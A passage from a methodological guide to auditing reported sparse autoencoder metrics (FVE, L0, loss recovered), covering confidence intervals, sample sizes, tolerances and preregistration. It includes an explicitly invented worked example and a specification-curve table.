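which is positive where the SAE does worse than its overall ratio and negative where it does better. Another method is the bootstrap, which recalculates the metric on many random samples of whole documents, drawn with replacement. Delisle and Tan did this with 75 articles and 1,000 repetitions to get intervals for their importance rankings. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but a ratio is a reasonable case for it. For clustered and paired comparisons, *evalci* (2026) provides ready-made software. It takes a table of individual results instead of two final scores, which is another reason to ask a developer for totals by document.

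Miller also gives a formula for the required sample size. For documents of equal length it becomes

$$n_{\text{docs}} = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega$ is the standard deviation between documents and $\delta$ is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. For a false alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the first factor is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or about 7.85. With $\omega = 0.07$, detecting a gap of 0.01 in delta loss takes about 385 documents. Detecting half that gap takes four times as many. If the developer's figure comes from its own random sample of the same size, both samples need about 770 documents for a gap of 0.01.

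### Deciding in advance what counts as disagreement

The tolerance should be the smallest gap that would change a decision about the SAE, and it has to be larger than the sampling error. Once the auditor has chosen it, the 95% interval for the gap leads to one of these verdicts:

| Interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely within the tolerance | Agreement |
| Entirely outside the tolerance | Disagreement |
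| Partly inside and partly outside | Undecided; more documents needed |

The last row keeps the auditor from treating a small sample as confirmation. Intervals as wide as those in the Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M log could include both no gap and a serious one.

The right tolerance depends on whether the auditor has the developer's text. When the auditor repeats the developer's calculation on the same tokens, there is no sampling error, so even a gap of 0.1 points in FVE deserves an explanation. If the developer's text is private, the auditor has to use different text and allow for the effect of that change. Delisle and Tan measured L0 on WikiText for 24 Gemma Scope SAEs and got values between 2% below and 18% above Google's labels, which come from its own evaluation. A tolerance of 5% would have flagged eight of the 24, all at the earliest layer tested in each model.

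In the same measurements, Llama Scope SAEs had an L0 of 29 to 35, below the 50 their developers intended. The difference could come from the text, the short sequences, the thresholds or the scaling. An auditor can't tell which from L0 alone, so the first step should be to compare latents on sequences stored by the developer.

Chanin offers another way to set a minimum tolerance. He ran six other SAEBench evaluations five times each on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ for the gap to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.004 for the most stable version of a test that measures how accurately one latent classifies text. For a test of whether removing 50 latents disrupts one concept without disrupting others, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

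An auditor can apply the same rule to FVE by drawing five samples of text. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, two results from single samples would have to differ by 1.2 points to count as different. Reconstruction metrics are a comparatively good basis for an audit. When Chanin trained four similar types of SAE from three random starts each, the differences between types clearly exceeded the noise on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction.

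### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. A developer claims that an SAE explains more than 90% of the variance in a chat assistant's activations, and reports an FVE of 91.4%, an L0 of 60.0 and a loss recovered of 98.5%. The developer evaluated the SAE on web text in 128-token sequences, included the BOS token in the metrics, replaced its activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and used zero ablation as the baseline for loss recovered. The loss was 3.00 with the original activations, 3.12 with the reconstructions spliced in and 11.00 with the activations ablated.

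The auditor's specification calls for 2,048-token conversations sampled from the assistant. The BOS token keeps its original activation and is excluded from the metrics, and the baseline is mean ablation. The auditor decides in advance that a gap between the reported and recomputed values will matter if it exceeds 3 points of FVE, 10% of L0 or 0.03 in delta loss.

After the control checks, the auditor gets these results, shown in the order of the changes:

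| Run | FVE | L0 | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's conventions | 91.4% | 60.0 | 0.120 | 98.5% |
| BOS left out | 78.0% | 60.4 | 0.118 | 98.0% |
| Sequences of 2,048 tokens | 76.5% | 62.5 | 0.130 | 97.9% |
| Conversations | 70.0% | 78.0 | 0.210 | 97.3% |
| Mean ablation (auditor's specification) | 70.0% | 78.0 | 0.210 | 95.0% |

The first row matches the developer's report exactly. With 400 conversations, the 95% intervals in the last row are 69.0 to 71.0% for FVE, 76.8 to 79.2 for L0, and 0.200 to 0.220 for delta loss. The auditor treats the reported figures as fixed claims, so only the audit's sampling error matters. All three intervals lie entirely outside the tolerances.

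The written verdict could be: "The developer calculated the reported figures correctly under its own conventions, but those figures do not support the claim about the assistant. On conversations, the SAE explains 70% of the variance, uses 78 latents per token and adds 0.21 to the loss. Of the 21.4-point difference in FVE, 14.9 points come from counting BOS in short sequences and 6.5 from the change from web text to conversations."

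In the verdict, BOS and sequence length count as one cause because their effects overlap. Leaving out BOS lowers FVE by 13.4 points at 128 tokens but by only 2.1 at 2,048, because BOS is a much smaller share of the data in longer sequences. If the auditor had lengthened the sequences first, length would have appeared responsible for 12.8 points.

Before the auditor changed the baseline, loss recovered fell by 1.2 points while delta loss rose by 75%, so the auditor would have had little warning from loss recovered alone.

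### The auditor's own choices

An auditor can select conventions too, whether to find fault with a developer or to keep a client satisfied. Other sciences usually guard against this with preregistration, which means publishing a plan before seeing the results. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers damage the credibility of their findings when they mistake explanations made after seeing the data for tests of predictions. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers should specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan where others can find it, and report every analysis they planned. An auditor who plans to test three layers therefore has to publish all three results.

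An audit differs from most experiments because the SAE already exists and the developer has published scores. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* advises that a plan can still be useful with existing data, since a dated, specific plan leaves less room for later adjustments. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, separates registering a prediction, which clarifies how a hypothesis came about, from registering an analysis plan, which clarifies how the evidence came about. An auditor mainly needs the analysis plan and doesn't have to predict the outcome.

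A registered plan can still be faulty. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a study of 16 psychology papers in which researchers often deviated from their registered plans, and it warns that strictly following a faulty plan can also produce invalid conclusions. An SAE audit plan could easily be faulty. For example, it might remove tokens with more than twenty times the median norm, and the auditor might then find that this removes nothing, as it did at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The auditor should be free to correct the threshold, but should date and explain the change and publish the results under both thresholds.

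Another protection is to show how the result varies across all defensible choices. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes listing every analysis that is justified, valid and not a near copy of another, plotting the results in order of size, and testing them jointly. Multiverse analysis also runs many reasonable analyses. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* cites the view that the two methods differ in how they display the results and in whether they use statistical tests to interpret them.

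For the invented SAE, two kinds of text, two lengths and two treatments of BOS give eight values of FVE:

| Text and BOS | 128 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web, BOS counted | 91.4% | 78.6% |
| Web, BOS left out | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Conversations, BOS counted | 88.9% | 72.7% |
| Conversations, BOS left out | 71.5% | 70.0% |

The developer reported the highest of the eight values, and the auditor's specification gave the lowest. A reader who saw only these two could not tell that both are extremes. The full table also shows that the claim of more than 90% depends on one particular combination.

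However, the eight analyses don't all answer the same question. A guide to research methods, *9.3 The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, excludes from a specification curve any analysis that changes the question or that no reasonable person would propose. The developer's claim is about an assistant, so only the four values for conversations test it. They range from 70.0% to 88.9%, and none supports the claim.

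The median of such a set shouldn't be treated as the correct value either, because it would fall if the auditor added more long contexts and rise if the developer added more short ones. The joint test is less useful here than in psychology, where it tests whether the results as a whole could have arisen without any real effect. Nobody doubts that an SAE reconstructs something, so the auditor can usually skip the test and report only the table. The auditor can also let the developer comment on the list of specifications before signing it, which makes a later complaint about the conventions less persuasive.

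### Training conditions or conditions of use

If an SAE was released with clear limits, its developer can reasonably object to an audit that tests it outside the conditions it was trained for. An auditor who can freely choose the text and its length could make almost any SAE look bad. If the documentation restricts the SAE to web text of up to 128 tokens with BOS excluded, a failure at 2,048 tokens doesn't contradict the developer's claims.

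The objection is much weaker when the developer recommends the SAE for studying a deployed model. The auditor can then follow Marks's suggestion and report the increase in loss at both the training length and arbitrary lengths. The figure at the training length shows whether the developer trained and measured the SAE properly, and the other shows whether it is fit for wider use. The test conditions should come from the developer's description of the intended use or from records of actual use, to limit the auditor's freedom in choosing them.

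An SAE's score can be lower under conditions of use even when the SAE works no less well there. The Pythia-160M SAE's FVE fell by about ten points when Delisle and Tan moved from short to long contexts. The share of variance in the dominant direction also fell, from 88% to 32%, while FVE outside that direction rose slightly, from 80.6% to 82.2%. The activations had changed, and an auditor who reported only the ordinary FVE would have wrongly blamed the SAE.
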